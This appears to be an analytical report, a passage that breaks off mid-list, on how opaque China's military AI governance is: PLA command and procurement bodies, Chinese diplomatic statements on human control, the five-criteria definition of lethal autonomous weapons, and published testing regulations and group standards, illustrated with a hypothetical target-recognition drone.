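# China's military AI governance: how opaque it is, and why no safety guidelines have been published

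## What would a military AI safety standard contain, and who would issue one in China?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Chinese Communist Party and is buying artificial intelligence for many purposes. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that three researchers analysed thousands of the PLA's procurement requests and found that it was testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and target acquisition. As far as outside researchers know, the PLA has not published any guidelines for making such systems safe or testing them. People make three different claims on this basis, each of which needs its own evidence: that the PLA has published no rule, that it has no rule, and that its safety practice is poor.

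The PLA's term for building AI into its weapons, command and support systems is intelligentization (智能化). Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, describes it as the last of three stages of modernization. Mechanization means fielding modern platforms, informatization means linking them to networks such as GPS, and intelligentization means adding AI, big data and other new technologies. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligentized warfare as "on the horizon", according to NIDS (2022), a Japanese defence research institute. Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines* reports that the leadership added the term to the PLA's official goals in 2020. The PLA now aims to advance all three stages together by 2027, according to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments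 Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025). In 2024, however, the unmanned systems that China advertised as using AI generally still needed operators to preprogram fixed targets, fly them remotely or supply extensive inputs.

### Who commands the PLA and buys its weapons

The Central Military Commission (CMC), a party body that Xi Jinping chairs, commands the PLA and issues its regulations. It does much of what a defence ministry does in other countries, deciding on strategy, equipment, personnel and funding, as The Star's *What is China’s Central Military Commission and how does it operate* (2026) explains. China's Ministry of National Defence mainly handles diplomacy and public relations. A state commission of the same name answers to the National People's Congress, the legislature, but it has the same members as the party commission and they work as one body. Under the "chairman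 responsibility system", the chairman decides all major questions of defence and military development. The commission began its current term in 2022 with seven members. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported that by late October 2026 only two remained, Xi and Gen. Zhang Shengmin, who helps to run the military's internal discipline.

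A binding rule on AI weapons would have to come from the Central Military Commission or an office under it, and a major one would probably need Xi's approval. A diplomat or a defence ministry spokesman can describe Chinese policy but does not command any unit.

The Equipment Development Department, one of fifteen departments below the commission's leadership, is responsible for weapons development and procurement. It ranks fifth in the protocol order compiled by Exovera (2024), a research company. The navy has its own equipment department, with offices for aircraft, ordnance, submarines and surface vessels. It also posts military representatives in cities with important arms factories and research institutes. These officers probably do front-line quality control during research and development, according to *PLA Navy Equipment Department & Support Department* (2025). If the PLA has a testing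 rule for AI, they would help enforce it on suppliers.

Most of those suppliers belong to the state. As of around 2019, nine state-owned enterprises and one research institute provided the vast majority of the PLA's equipment, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. Each works mainly in one sector, such as shipbuilding, electronics or land systems, under heavy direction from military and civilian leaders.

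AI has brought other firms into defence work, partly through military-civil fusion, the national policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military development. Hu Jintao introduced the policy in 2007, and Xi made it central to the defence agenda. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned enterprises and research institutions with long-standing military ties were still the leading contractors. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, close to three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that private firms are also the main suppliers of the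 PLA's tools built on the Chinese model DeepSeek.

A safety standard that circulated only among the big arms groups would not reach many of the firms now selling AI to the PLA. The PLA could reach them without publishing the standard, for instance by writing its requirements into each contract or by showing it to firms with a security clearance.

### Four documents that "safety guidelines" can mean

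A statement of principle commits a government to a general aim, such as keeping humans responsible for the use of force. It is written mainly for other governments and the public, and it contains no criteria that a test engineer could measure a system against.

A binding directive is an order within the armed forces that specifies who must approve a system, at what stage, and how much control a human must keep over it. The best-known example is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. In China, the Central Military Commission (CMC) would be the natural body to issue one.

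A test and evaluation standard sets out how to check that a system works safely and as intended, before and after a unit receives it. The CMC issued general regulations on equipment testing in 2022. Detailed requirements for AI could follow as a national military standard (GJB). GJBs are technical standards for Chinese military equipment, and their circulation is often restricted. The Equipment Development Department would be the body most likely to oversee one for AI.

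A weapons review determines whether international law would prohibit the use of a weapon in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to conduct one when it develops or acquires a new weapon, but does not require it to publish the findings. It is harder to infer from the organisation chart which Chinese office would conduct such a review.

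A statement of principle has little purpose unless others can read it, but a directive, test standard or weapons review can be fully effective in secret, as long as the officers, engineers and lawyers who need it have copies. A military that keeps most things secret would therefore tend to publish its principles and withhold the rest, whether its rules were good or bad.

### What a test standard contains

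Chinese experts have helped to write a detailed public outline of a military AI test standard, though not on behalf of the PLA. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, summarises a white paper that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed in December 2024. The experts worked for nearly two years in unofficial "track 2" talks, so the paper does not bind any government.

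It starts from the premise that AI needs different testing from older equipment. An AI model learns from data, so skewed or corrupted data can damage it in ways that are hard to see. Developers can update it often, and some models keep learning after deployment. An adversary can attack both the data and the model. A single round of trials before fielding therefore covers only one version of the system, under one set of conditions.

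The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), has 22 practices, lettered A to V. They cover design and deployment, and the last group covers standards, incidents and building confidence between states. To see how they would apply, suppose a supplier offers the PLA a drone with a camera and a model that labels the vehicles it detects as missile launchers, lorries or ambulances. The PLA is interested in such systems. Stokes cites an earlier study of 343 PLA equipment contracts in which automated target recognition was one of seven areas of AI investment.

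| Model practice | What it would mean for the drone's model |
|---|---|
| A: realistic data | Testers use footage from the drone's own camera at its operating height, with smoke, netting and decoys. Synthetic images only fill gaps, and testers record where every image came from. |
| B: clear metrics | Testers report missed launchers and wrongly labelled civilian vehicles as separate figures. |
| D: continual testing | Testers repeat the trials after a model update and before the drone moves to a different environment. |
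| E: edge cases | Testers try fog, partial views and unfamiliar vehicles, and confirm that the drone can fall back to a safe mode. |
| F: simulation | The test plan specifies how much of the evidence comes from simulation and how testers will validate the simulation. |
| H: human supervision | Operators work under realistic conditions, and testers measure whether they catch wrong labels in time. |
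| K: integration | Testers try the model together with the drone, its data link and any weapon, as well as alone. |
| M: catastrophic errors | Testers list the worst mistakes in advance, and a "red team" of mock attackers tries to provoke them. |
| N: monitoring | The unit compares performance in service with the original goals and corrects any shortfall. |

The choice of metric can determine whether a model meets the standard. Suppose, with invented figures, that the drone passes over 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers. The model finds 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 980 vehicles, so it flags 19 launchers and about 20 other vehicles. The supplier could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 98 per cent, yet half of the model's alarms would be false. A limit on false alarms would exclude this model, which would pass a standard with only an accuracy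 threshold.

Stricter thresholds also require larger trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the model mistakes fewer than 1 in 100 ambulances for launchers, testers need to run it on about 300 independent ambulance images without a single such mistake. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 images. After an update, the old results no longer prove much, because the retrained model may fail on images the previous version classified correctly. Since repeating the full trial takes so much testing, a standard has to settle which updates require it and which need only a shorter one. The model practices allow the depth of retesting to vary but do not specify it.

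The 22 practices also contain no numbers. Practice I comes closest, requiring testers to specify "negligible limits" for errors in critical decision-support and weapon-control systems, and then check that the system stays within them. It applies only to systems with generative AI, such as large language models. It does not cover an ordinary image-recognition model, although the performance indicators in practice B could serve the same purpose. A government that accepted all 22 practices would still have to set the error rates, the sample sizes and the conditions for a pass, which make up most of the standard.

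### What the other documents would require of the drone

A statement of principle would require very little of weapons suppliers. If China declared that humans must remain responsible for attacks, a supplier could comply by building a drone that waits for an operator to confirm each target, or perhaps one that attacks on its own once a commander has approved the mission.

A directive would specify whether a drone may only propose a target or may also strike it, which officer must approve the system before development and again before fielding, and whether a unit may install an updated model without new approval. It might also confine the drone to certain areas or types of target. The test results would go to the approving officer, who, rather than the engineers, would decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

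In a weapons review, lawyers would assess whether forces can use the drone in line with the law of armed conflict, including the duty to distinguish military targets from civilians. They cannot judge that without error figures, which is why practice J ties testing to legal review. Their answer might depend on the setting, since a model that confuses ambulances with launchers might be lawful to use against warships on the open sea but unlawful in a city. If an update changed the pattern of errors, they may need to review the drone again.

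### Three levels of opacity

A rule can be opaque to outsiders at three levels. They may not know whether it exists, they may know that it exists but not what it says, or they may be unable to tell whether anyone follows it.

The CMC's military strategic guidelines, which set the PLA's priorities for planning and modernization, "are not publicly available". The US Department of Defense describes their purpose, dates their last update to 2019, and judges that the CMC "probably" began a new revision in late 2022. The leadership set the PLA's goals for 2027 at an expanded CMC meeting in late 2019 but did not announce them until October 2020. China has still not revealed the goals' significant requirements.

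Given that record, the lack of a published AI rule is weak evidence that the PLA has no rule. How weak depends on how often the PLA publishes its rules. An analyst might start with a 50 per cent estimate that an AI testing rule exists. If the PLA published nine in ten of its internal rules, finding no published rule would lower that estimate to about 9 per cent. If it published one in ten, the estimate would fall only to about 47 per cent. The true rate is unknown, but the treatment of the strategic guidelines suggests it is low. This does not justify assuming that a secret rule exists. Showing that one does would require positive evidence, such as a mention in state media, a reference number in a tender or a citation by a military engineer.

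Publishing a standard would reveal less about whether militaries follow it. Practice T encourages states to release their documentation standards, their criteria for test rigour and accident severity, and their legal review procedures, as far as national security allows. These documents describe the rules, so a reader with all of them would still not know whether a given drone had passed its trials or whether its unit had skipped the retest.

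The PLA's rules alone would not show whether its practice is safe, because a military can ignore a good rule and a careful engineering team can test well without any rule specific to AI. Some evidence about practice is available even without the rules. McFaul and colleagues count test and evaluation technologies among the AI-related goods in the PLA's award notices, so the PLA is spending money on testing, though the notices do not establish how good that testing is. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers and researchers, defence engineers and academics. These experts appeared worried that the PLA's military standards and its testing and evaluation practices were not robust enough, and many had misgivings about using untrustworthy AI in military settings. Their articles predate much of the PLA's recent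 buying, so they are better evidence about the early 2020s than about 2026.

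## What has China said publicly about safe military AI?

Since 2021 China has spoken publicly a good deal about military AI, mostly through diplomats at the United Nations. It has repeatedly asked all countries to keep weapons under human control and to avoid an AI arms race. Its statements set out principles and proposals to other governments, but they contain no orders to the PLA and no test that a supplier could pass or fail.

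### Statements from 2021 to 2024

China's arms control envoy, Li Song, presented the country's main position paper on military AI to a UN conference in December 2021, as SCMP's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* reports. The conference was reviewing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In the paper, China (2021) called on "countries, especially major countries" to develop military AI prudently, not to seek absolute military advantage, and never to use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. It also asked them to train operators, hold humans ultimately responsible, regulate AI by tier and category, and avoid the premature use of technologies that may have serious consequences.

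China's most concrete demand is that humans should be able to suspend a weapon at any time. An armed drone would need a stop command and a data link to carry it. China did not specify how quickly the drone must stop or what it should do if an enemy jams the link, and an engineer would have to know both. It also did not specify who decides that a technology is premature. A position paper sets out for other governments what China wants from international talks, and it does not bind the PLA.

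Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, which concerns AI in general, in 2023. Its main military point is a call for all countries, especially major ones, to be "prudent and responsible" in researching, developing and using AI in the military field, as summarised in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). Like the position paper, the initiative is a recommendation to other states and contains no instructions for the PLA.

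In November 2024 Xi and the US president, Joe Biden, agreed that nuclear weapons must always remain under human control. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University calls this a "clear red line" in the essay collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). As chairman of the CMC, Xi could order the PLA to follow this principle, but the agreement itself is not an order.

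The principle also leaves a lot of room for AI. A human could make the final decision to launch while relying on an AI system's warning of an incoming attack. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic. Qi Haotian, who teaches security studies at Peking University, argues in the same collection that the hardest problem, more than "controlling the button", is that militaries are embedding AI at many points in large systems of people and machines, any of which could mislead the person who decides.

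The two governments were slow to follow up. A commentary in Breaking Defense (2025) suggested that Xi and Donald Trump have their governments work out how to implement and verify the agreement. In early May 2026, CNAS (2026) noted that the two sides had held no further AI discussions since Trump and Xi met in South Korea the previous October. When the two leaders met in Beijing later that month, they agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

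### The 2025 proposal for testing by risk level

The Foreign Ministry's April 2025 text, which China submitted to the UN under a General Assembly resolution, comes closer to addressing test standards than the earlier statements do. It proposes "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with "tiered and categorized management". This could be read as describing how the PLA tests AI, or a system that China is building.

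The wording suggests that the proposal is a recommendation for all states. It appears in a list of "ideas and suggestions" for the international community, and its grammatical subject is "we". The next sentence begins "All countries should" and lists improvements to each country's own laws, regulations, ethical guidelines and training. When China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes what China itself has done, it mentions only diplomacy, such as submitting the 2021 paper and proposing the 2023 initiative. It mentions no PLA test, test centre or rule.

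The proposal is also far from usable. It does not define the risk levels, specify what tests each level requires, or identify who would assign a system to one. For example, the lowest level might cover software that schedules lorry repairs and require only a short trial. The highest might cover a drone's target-recognition model and allow it to mistake no more than 1 in 1,000 ambulances for missile launchers. A middle level might allow 1 in 100 and so require a much smaller trial. These figures are invented, but a usable scheme would need limits of this kind.

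It would also need a definition of risk, because China's proposal fits either of two scales. A scale based on the damage a machine can do directly would put a reconnaissance drone near the bottom, since it carries no explosives. A scale based on escalation might put the same drone near the top if it passed targets to missile units during a confrontation with the United States.

The ministry did not cite an existing Chinese system of tiered testing, although doing so would have made its proposal more persuasive. This omission is only weak evidence that the PLA had no mature system in early 2025, because diplomats may not know the PLA's internal rules or may not be allowed to mention them. The proposal itself does not show that the PLA lacks such a system, since a government can recommend to others what it already does at home.

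### The 2025 white paper

In November 2025 the information office of the State Council, China's cabinet, published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper with a section on military AI. The white paper repeats the principles of human control and human responsibility, and promises that China will not enter an AI arms race. Its stated audience is "countries around the world". In *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (2025), the China analyst Sabine Mokry reads it as part of an effort to shape international rules, and says China now presents itself as a "rule-shaper" in arms control.

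One sentence does concern China's own conduct. In it, China says that it is acting against proliferation and strengthening education in military ethics and security. It also stresses that a mechanism for responding to risks and a quality control system, which would include testing, are necessary, but does not say that it has either.

By contrast, the same white paper says China has "strict laws and regulations and reliable technical means" for safely storing and transporting its nuclear warheads and for training with them. It does not reproduce those laws, so the government is evidently willing to say that secret or little-known safety rules exist. The government could have made the same claim about AI without revealing any details, but it did not. This is better evidence than the lack of a published rule, and it suggests that the PLA's quality control for AI was incomplete in late 2025.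 However, the evidence is still only one sentence in an English translation, from a government office outside the military chain of command. The PLA could also have had test rules for particular AI systems without having anything its leaders would call a quality control system.

In a passage on nuclear transparency, China's State Council Information Office argues that in the current security situation "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance". This view may help to explain why China publishes principles on military AI and so little else. Li Chijiang, a foreign ministry official, led China's delegation to a February 2026 summit on military AI in Spain, whose declaration China did not sign. He said there that China would "maintain policy transparency", according to the ministry's account in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility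 Declaration*. By that measure, China can consider itself open once it has announced that humans will control its weapons, and it has no obligation to publish technical details such as a test standard.

### Statements in 2026

In March 2026, a journalist asked Jiang Bin, spokesman for China's Ministry of National Defence, about reports that the US Department of War wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI and had used AI tools extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang replied that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026). He warned against letting AI "excessively affect war decisions" and against giving algorithms power over life and death.

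The word "excessively" allows for some AI influence on war decisions, and Jiang did not say how much would be too much. He would presumably accept a decision-support system that proposes ten targets to a commander, but it is less clear what he would think of a commander who approves all ten within a minute. His remarks mainly criticized the United States. They did not commit the PLA to any procedure, and his ministry could not have imposed one.

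China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, restated the country's position at UN discussions on military AI in June. Shen called the military use of AI an "irreversible trend" and said that weapons should remain under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

Xi's speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July carried more political weight, but it was about civilian AI and global governance. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) said that countries should ensure that AI is "always under human control" and should set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. He added that China was continuously improving its own AI laws and ethical principles. He did not mention weapons or the armed forces, and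 he was speaking as president to foreign guests. The PLA's English-language news site carried Xinhua's summary, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). Officers may well take the speech as a sign of what their commander wants, but it contains no instructions for them.

In September the defence minister, Dong Jun, also urged other governments to strengthen control over AI, as Vedomosti's *Министр обороны Китая призвал страны усилить контроль над ИИ* (2026) reports. He was speaking at the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing that drew delegates from nearly 100 countries and regions, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026).

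### Which autonomous weapons would China ban?

China has been more precise about lethal autonomous weapons, which can kill without a human directing each attack. In 2018 it proposed a five-feature definition that *China's position on autonomous weapons* calls "somewhat narrow". China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) used the same five features as a test for "unacceptable" weapons. It suggested that states consider prohibiting weapons with all five through a treaty modelled on the existing ban on blinding lasers.

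The drone from the earlier example would illustrate what the test leaves out if it carried a warhead and could attack anything its model labels a missile launcher. An operator chooses the search area and can call the drone back, but does not approve each target.

| Criterion | What China means by it | Does the armed drone meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A sufficient lethal payload and the means to use it | Yes. It carries a warhead. |
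| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Arguably not. It picks its own targets, but the operator can intervene. |
| No possibility of termination | Once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it | No. The operator can call it back. |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No. It attacks only what it labels a launcher. |
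| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No. Its model does not change in flight. |

The drone clearly meets only one of the five criteria, so the ban would not cover it, regardless of its accuracy. With the error rates in the earlier example, about half of its attacks would hit the wrong vehicle, but it would still not be "indiscriminate" in China's sense because it is designed to distinguish between targets.

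A weapon that met all five criteria would be of little use to any army, because it would kill regardless of target, change in ways its makers did not expect, and ignore its own commander's order to stop. China could support banning it without giving up anything the PLA is likely to want. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, a legal analysis published at West Point, stresses that the criteria are cumulative, so a weapon that falls short of any one of them can be autonomous as long as there is "appropriate" human involvement. The 2022 paper presents its list as open to further characteristics, but adding a sixth would make the ban even narrower, because a weapon would have to meet all six to be banned.

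China's other category, "acceptable" weapons, has stricter requirements. These weapons may be highly autonomous, but humans must be able to suspend them at any time, and their use must comply with the laws of war. A drone that hit the wrong vehicle half the time would probably not qualify if it were used around civilian traffic.

Some weapons also fit neither category. If the drone keeps attacking after an enemy jams its data link, nobody can suspend it, so it is not "acceptable". It is not "unacceptable" either, because it still tries to distinguish between targets and does not learn. Jamming is common in modern war, so this case is likely to arise, but the paper does not settle what should happen to such weapons.

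The status of drones that only find targets is also unclear. China gave intelligence and reconnaissance drones as examples of systems whose autonomy plays no part in the "killing chain" and therefore raises no humanitarian concern. Two paragraphs later, it listed observation as part of that chain. A drone that labels launchers for a missile battery could therefore count as inside or outside the chain, and so could decision-support software that recommends targets. An error by either could kill people, however the system is classified.

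China defended its narrow definition by arguing that autonomy in some functions need not make a weapon indiscriminate, and that a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defences and their right to use the technology peacefully. It also encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. These concerns are reasonable, because some defensive systems have to react faster than a person can, and a ban on every weapon with some autonomy would include them. But they don't explain why a weapon should have to meet all five criteria. For example, a ban on any weapon that nobody can shut down would still allow most defensive systems.

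Even the narrow ban is not close to being agreed. China's *Working paper* (2025) calls the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons the most appropriate forum and emphasises consensus, which in practice lets a single country block an agreement. In November 2026 the talks ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028.

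### Do these texts already amount to governance?

Some Chinese scholars think outsiders give China too little credit for these texts. In a June 2026 essay, Qi Haotian compares them with two American documents. The first, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The second, a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, calls for legal compliance and safeguards against bias, accidents and unintended escalation. Qi concludes that China's efforts have taken "a similar but somewhat more explicitly regulatory form".

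China has called for broadly accepted rules under the UN and supports a treaty ban on at least some weapons, while the American declaration is not legally binding. China's position has also been consistent. Over five years, its diplomats, defence officials and president have all endorsed human control, which would make it embarrassing for the PLA to reject the principle openly. Qi sees no basic conflict between China's principles and American ideas of "responsible" AI.

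The comparison is much weaker on each country's internal controls. Qi writes that there have been efforts "within both countries" to restrain the riskiest uses of AI. His American example is a directive that binds the Pentagon, but his Chinese examples, which are the 2021 position paper, the 2023 initiative and China's diplomacy, all concern what states in general should do. He does not name a Chinese rule that binds the PLA, perhaps because he does not know of one or is not free to cite it.

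China has published several statements of principle, the first of the four kinds of document that "safety guidelines" can mean. None of these texts could serve as a directive, because none names the officer who must approve an AI weapon or the stage at which approval is required. The 2025 proposal for risk levels is about test standards but contains no tests. The 2021 paper asks countries to ensure that new weapons comply with international law but doesn't describe how lawyers should review them. At a seminar held by CISS, a Tsinghua University research centre, Chinese experts were still discussing whether the Article 36 duty to review new weapons applies to autonomous ones.

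The phrase "human control" gives Chinese officers little guidance, even if, in armed forces that belong to the party, they follow leaders' statements without waiting for a formal rule. "Controllability" has been a constant theme of Chinese AI policy, but what officials mean by control "can vary widely", according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, and sometimes they mean political control. An officer could apply "human control" both to a drone that waits for approval before every strike and to one that does not, and the two would need different tests.

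In the 2022 paper, China proposed that countries decide on "their own specific measures and implementation mechanism" for acceptable autonomous weapons. For China, those measures would be internal military regulations and technical standards. Its diplomats have not said whether the PLA has written them.

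## Which Chinese testing rules and technical standards cover military AI?

The PLA has binding rules on testing its equipment, and they almost certainly apply to equipment that uses AI. Outsiders know that these rules exist and roughly what they are about, but not what they require. The most detailed public Chinese test requirements for military equipment that uses AI come from a professional society. Arms makers helped write them, but they are voluntary, and there is no public sign that the PLA includes them in its contracts.

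### The 2022 testing regulations

On 10 February 2022 Xi put into force regulations on testing and assessing military equipment. They have 56 articles in 11 chapters and "serve as the fundamental rule of relevant work", according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022). The announcement is three sentences long and does not mention AI.

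Grevatt's *China introduces equipment testing guidelines* gives a fuller account of the regulations, based on Chinese state media. They cover performance testing over a system's life, combat trials and assessments in service, and are "fully focused on preparing for wars". They also refer to the PLA's pursuit of intelligentization, so the drafters had AI in mind, at least as a goal. This doesn't show that any article of the regulations explains how to test it.

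An armed drone is military equipment with or without an AI model, so the PLA would presumably have to put it through these stages. The in-service assessments matter most for AI because a supplier can replace the model after the combat trials. It is less clear whether the regulations cover software that a headquarters buys separately, such as a chatbot that summarises intelligence reports.

Even the full text would probably not specify how to test the drone's model. Its 56 articles have to cover every kind of equipment and the division of responsibilities, which leaves little room for error rates or sample sizes, which would belong in a technical standard.

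The PLA announced two related sets of regulations in much the same way, publicising each one and its purpose but apparently not releasing the articles themselves. New procurement rules took effect on 1 November 2021. Cranny-Evans, Cociani and Dominguez wrote at the time, in *China introduces new military equipment procurement regulations*, that "very few details have emerged" about them. Revised rules on equipment research followed on 1 March 2025. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025) reports that these have 49 articles in eight chapters and that their subjects include quality control, acceptance procedures and safety.

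The PLA therefore has a general testing rule that applies to AI. Whether it also has one written specifically for AI depends mostly on its technical standards.

### How military standards become visible

At least some national military standards (GJBs) are less secret than the regulations. The CMC Equipment Development Department's *Requirements for equipment inspection and acceptance* (GJB 3677B-2023) is available in full. The department's contract supervision bureau proposed it, and the army's bureau of military representatives in Chongqing drafted it. A military publisher printed it without a secrecy marking, though a notice forbids reproduction. A copy is now in the online repository of the National Space Science Center, a research institute.

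The same repository also holds the CMC Equipment Development Department's *Terms for equipment procurement contract surveillance* (2023). A Nanjing university's website hosts *Terms for equipments quality management* (2006), from the PLA General Armaments Department, which issued such standards at the time. Engineers also discuss standards in open journals. *Analysis of GJB 5109A-2022, General requirement of metrology support of armament* (Ma, Hu and Li, 2024) compares the old and new versions of a standard on calibrating and testing equipment, so readers can learn about its contents without having the text.

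All of these documents cover routine matters of inspection, vocabulary and measurement. A standard that listed the conditions under which a targeting model fails would be much more useful to an enemy, so the PLA would have a stronger reason to restrict it. The GJBs available to outsiders are therefore probably not typical of the restricted ones.

The acceptance standard does not mention AI, but it would apply when a military representative decides whether to accept a batch of the drones from the earlier example. The supplier first inspects the drones and applies for acceptance. The representative checks that the supplier's quality system works and that any design changes have been approved, and then tests either every drone or a sample. If the batch fails, the supplier must find the cause, fix it and resubmit. After a second failure, the representative rejects the batch and suspends further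 inspections.

This procedure suits hardware better than AI. Testing a sample of drones can reveal faults that differ from one drone to the next, such as a loose connector. But every drone in the batch has the same model, so testers need more images, rather than more drones, to learn more about how often the model mistakes ambulances for launchers.

The representative also judges the drones against the contract and the approved technical documents, and has to check false alarms only if one of them sets a limit. An updated model would presumably count as a design change and need approval, but the standard does not specify what testing the approval requires.

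Two further provisions matter for AI suppliers. When the military buys a civilian product, a qualified outside laboratory generally does the testing, though the representative still makes the decision. This could apply to many of the private firms that now sell AI to the PLA. If the responsible authority agrees, equipment can also leave the factory before acceptance testing is complete. The remaining tests are then done during a unit's training, and the equipment gets its final certificate only after passing them.

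GJB 3677B is also evidence that other rules exist. It cites interim regulations on supervising procurement contracts, which the CMC issued on 28 February 2022 as Order No. 10 of that year.

PLA units also write their own standards. *Standardization Practice of Test Data Exchange and Sharing of Aviation Equipment* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes how a PLA unit and an air force representative office dealt with a large volume of test data that was hard to share because its codes were inconsistent and nobody had settled what could be shared or with whom. Ye, Fu and colleagues wrote standards for classifying the data and controlling access to it, and built a platform to share it. Testers of AI models need this sort of data. The article does not name the aircraft or equipment involved, and standards at this level are unlikely to appear in any public catalogue.

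### A proposed framework for intelligent weapons

Xu (2020), an engineer at CETC, the state-owned military electronics group, argued in *Research on the standard system framework of intelligent weaponry* that AI weapons needed their own system of standards. Xu reviewed typical uses of such weapons and the existing standards in China and abroad, then proposed a framework and priorities for future standards.

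Xu defines intelligent weapons as weapons that use AI to perceive, decide and act with some autonomy, and that can cooperate and learn. They are meant to operate without direct human control while still working closely with people. Xu argues that these features make them markedly different from civilian AI products. If so, the PLA could not simply adopt civilian standards. Xu also describes standardization as a way to seize the technological high ground, so safety was not its only purpose.

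Xu worked at CETC's standardization research centre and would probably have known about restricted standards as well as public ones. Xu was still proposing a framework, which suggests that the PLA did not have a complete set of AI weapon standards in 2020. This fits the complaints about weak standards that CSET found in Chinese military journals from 2020 to 2022. Neither source shows what standards the PLA has written since.

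### The 2025 group standards

In late 2025 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a professional society, issued group standards that come much closer to what a tester of military AI would need. *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems* (2025) appeared on 12 September. *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025), a test procedure for groups of drones, vehicles and boats, followed on 29 September.

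On 20 November the institute issued three more standards: *Technical requirements for functional safety of complex intelligent systems* (2025), *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems* (2025) and *Technical requirements for maintainability of complex intelligent systems* (2025). Anyone can read them on a national platform for group standards.

| Standard | One of its requirements | Some of its drafters | GJBs among its normative references |
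|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | When the model is unsure, the system must check again, call in a human or choose cautiously | Shipbuilding, ordnance and CETC institutes; University of Warwick | None |
| Verification tests | Systems pass from simulation to field trials, with a review after each stage | China Flight Test Establishment; drone maker Zhuhai Ziyan | None |
| Functional safety | An independent monitor overrides unsafe outputs | Shipbuilding, ordnance and CETC institutes | None |
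| Testability | Assessors grade how easily a system can be tested, from A to E | Shipbuilding, ordnance and CETC institutes | None |
| Maintainability | Decision-making systems have an emergency stop | Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute; CETC institute | Three |

Beihang University in Beijing is the first-listed drafter of all of these except the verification tests. The shipbuilding institutes belong to China State Shipbuilding Corporation, and the Shenyang institute belongs to AVIC, the state aircraft maker. These organisations have experience designing and testing weapons, and could use the standards in their own work without an order from the PLA.

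None of the titles contains the word "military", and parts of the texts are clearly civilian. The institute's functional safety standard uses much of the vocabulary of self-driving cars, and lists breaking traffic law as one of the ways a planning model can fail. A farming company from Zhejiang province helped draft the verification tests. Most of the normative references, the documents needed to apply a standard, are also civilian.

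But the verification tests are clearly meant for combat as well. Testers create a battlefield with disguised and deceptive targets and score how often the system correctly judges the enemy's threat level and intentions. Field trials include surrounding a moving target and coping with electronic jamming. The maintainability standard refers to GJBs on reliability terms, maintainability testing and equipment support, which a purely civilian product would not need. These can fairly be described as dual-use standards that cover some military AI, but not as PLA standards.

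These group standards are voluntary, and a professional society cannot give orders to a military unit. A PLA buyer could still make one binding by writing it into a contract, since the military representative would then have to check compliance with it under GJB 3677B. This would give the PLA detailed AI requirements without a GJB on AI. A tender or contract that cited one of the standards would be good evidence that the PLA uses them this way.

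### How one requirement would work

The functional safety standard requires a "safety monitor" alongside a complex AI model, a separate program simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that it works as intended. The monitor compares the model's outputs with fixed limits and can override the model. On the armed drone, which picks its own targets within an area an operator has chosen, the requirement would work roughly as follows.

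1. Engineers list what could go wrong. They rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often the drone is exposed to it, and whether anyone could still prevent harm. Attacking an ambulance would rank near the top.
2. They define the conditions in which the drone is meant to operate, such as daylight, light rain and a particular range of heights.
3. They turn the safety goals into limits that a simple program can check. For instance, the drone must not attack outside its search area, within 500 metres of a marked hospital, or when the model's confidence is below 95 per cent.
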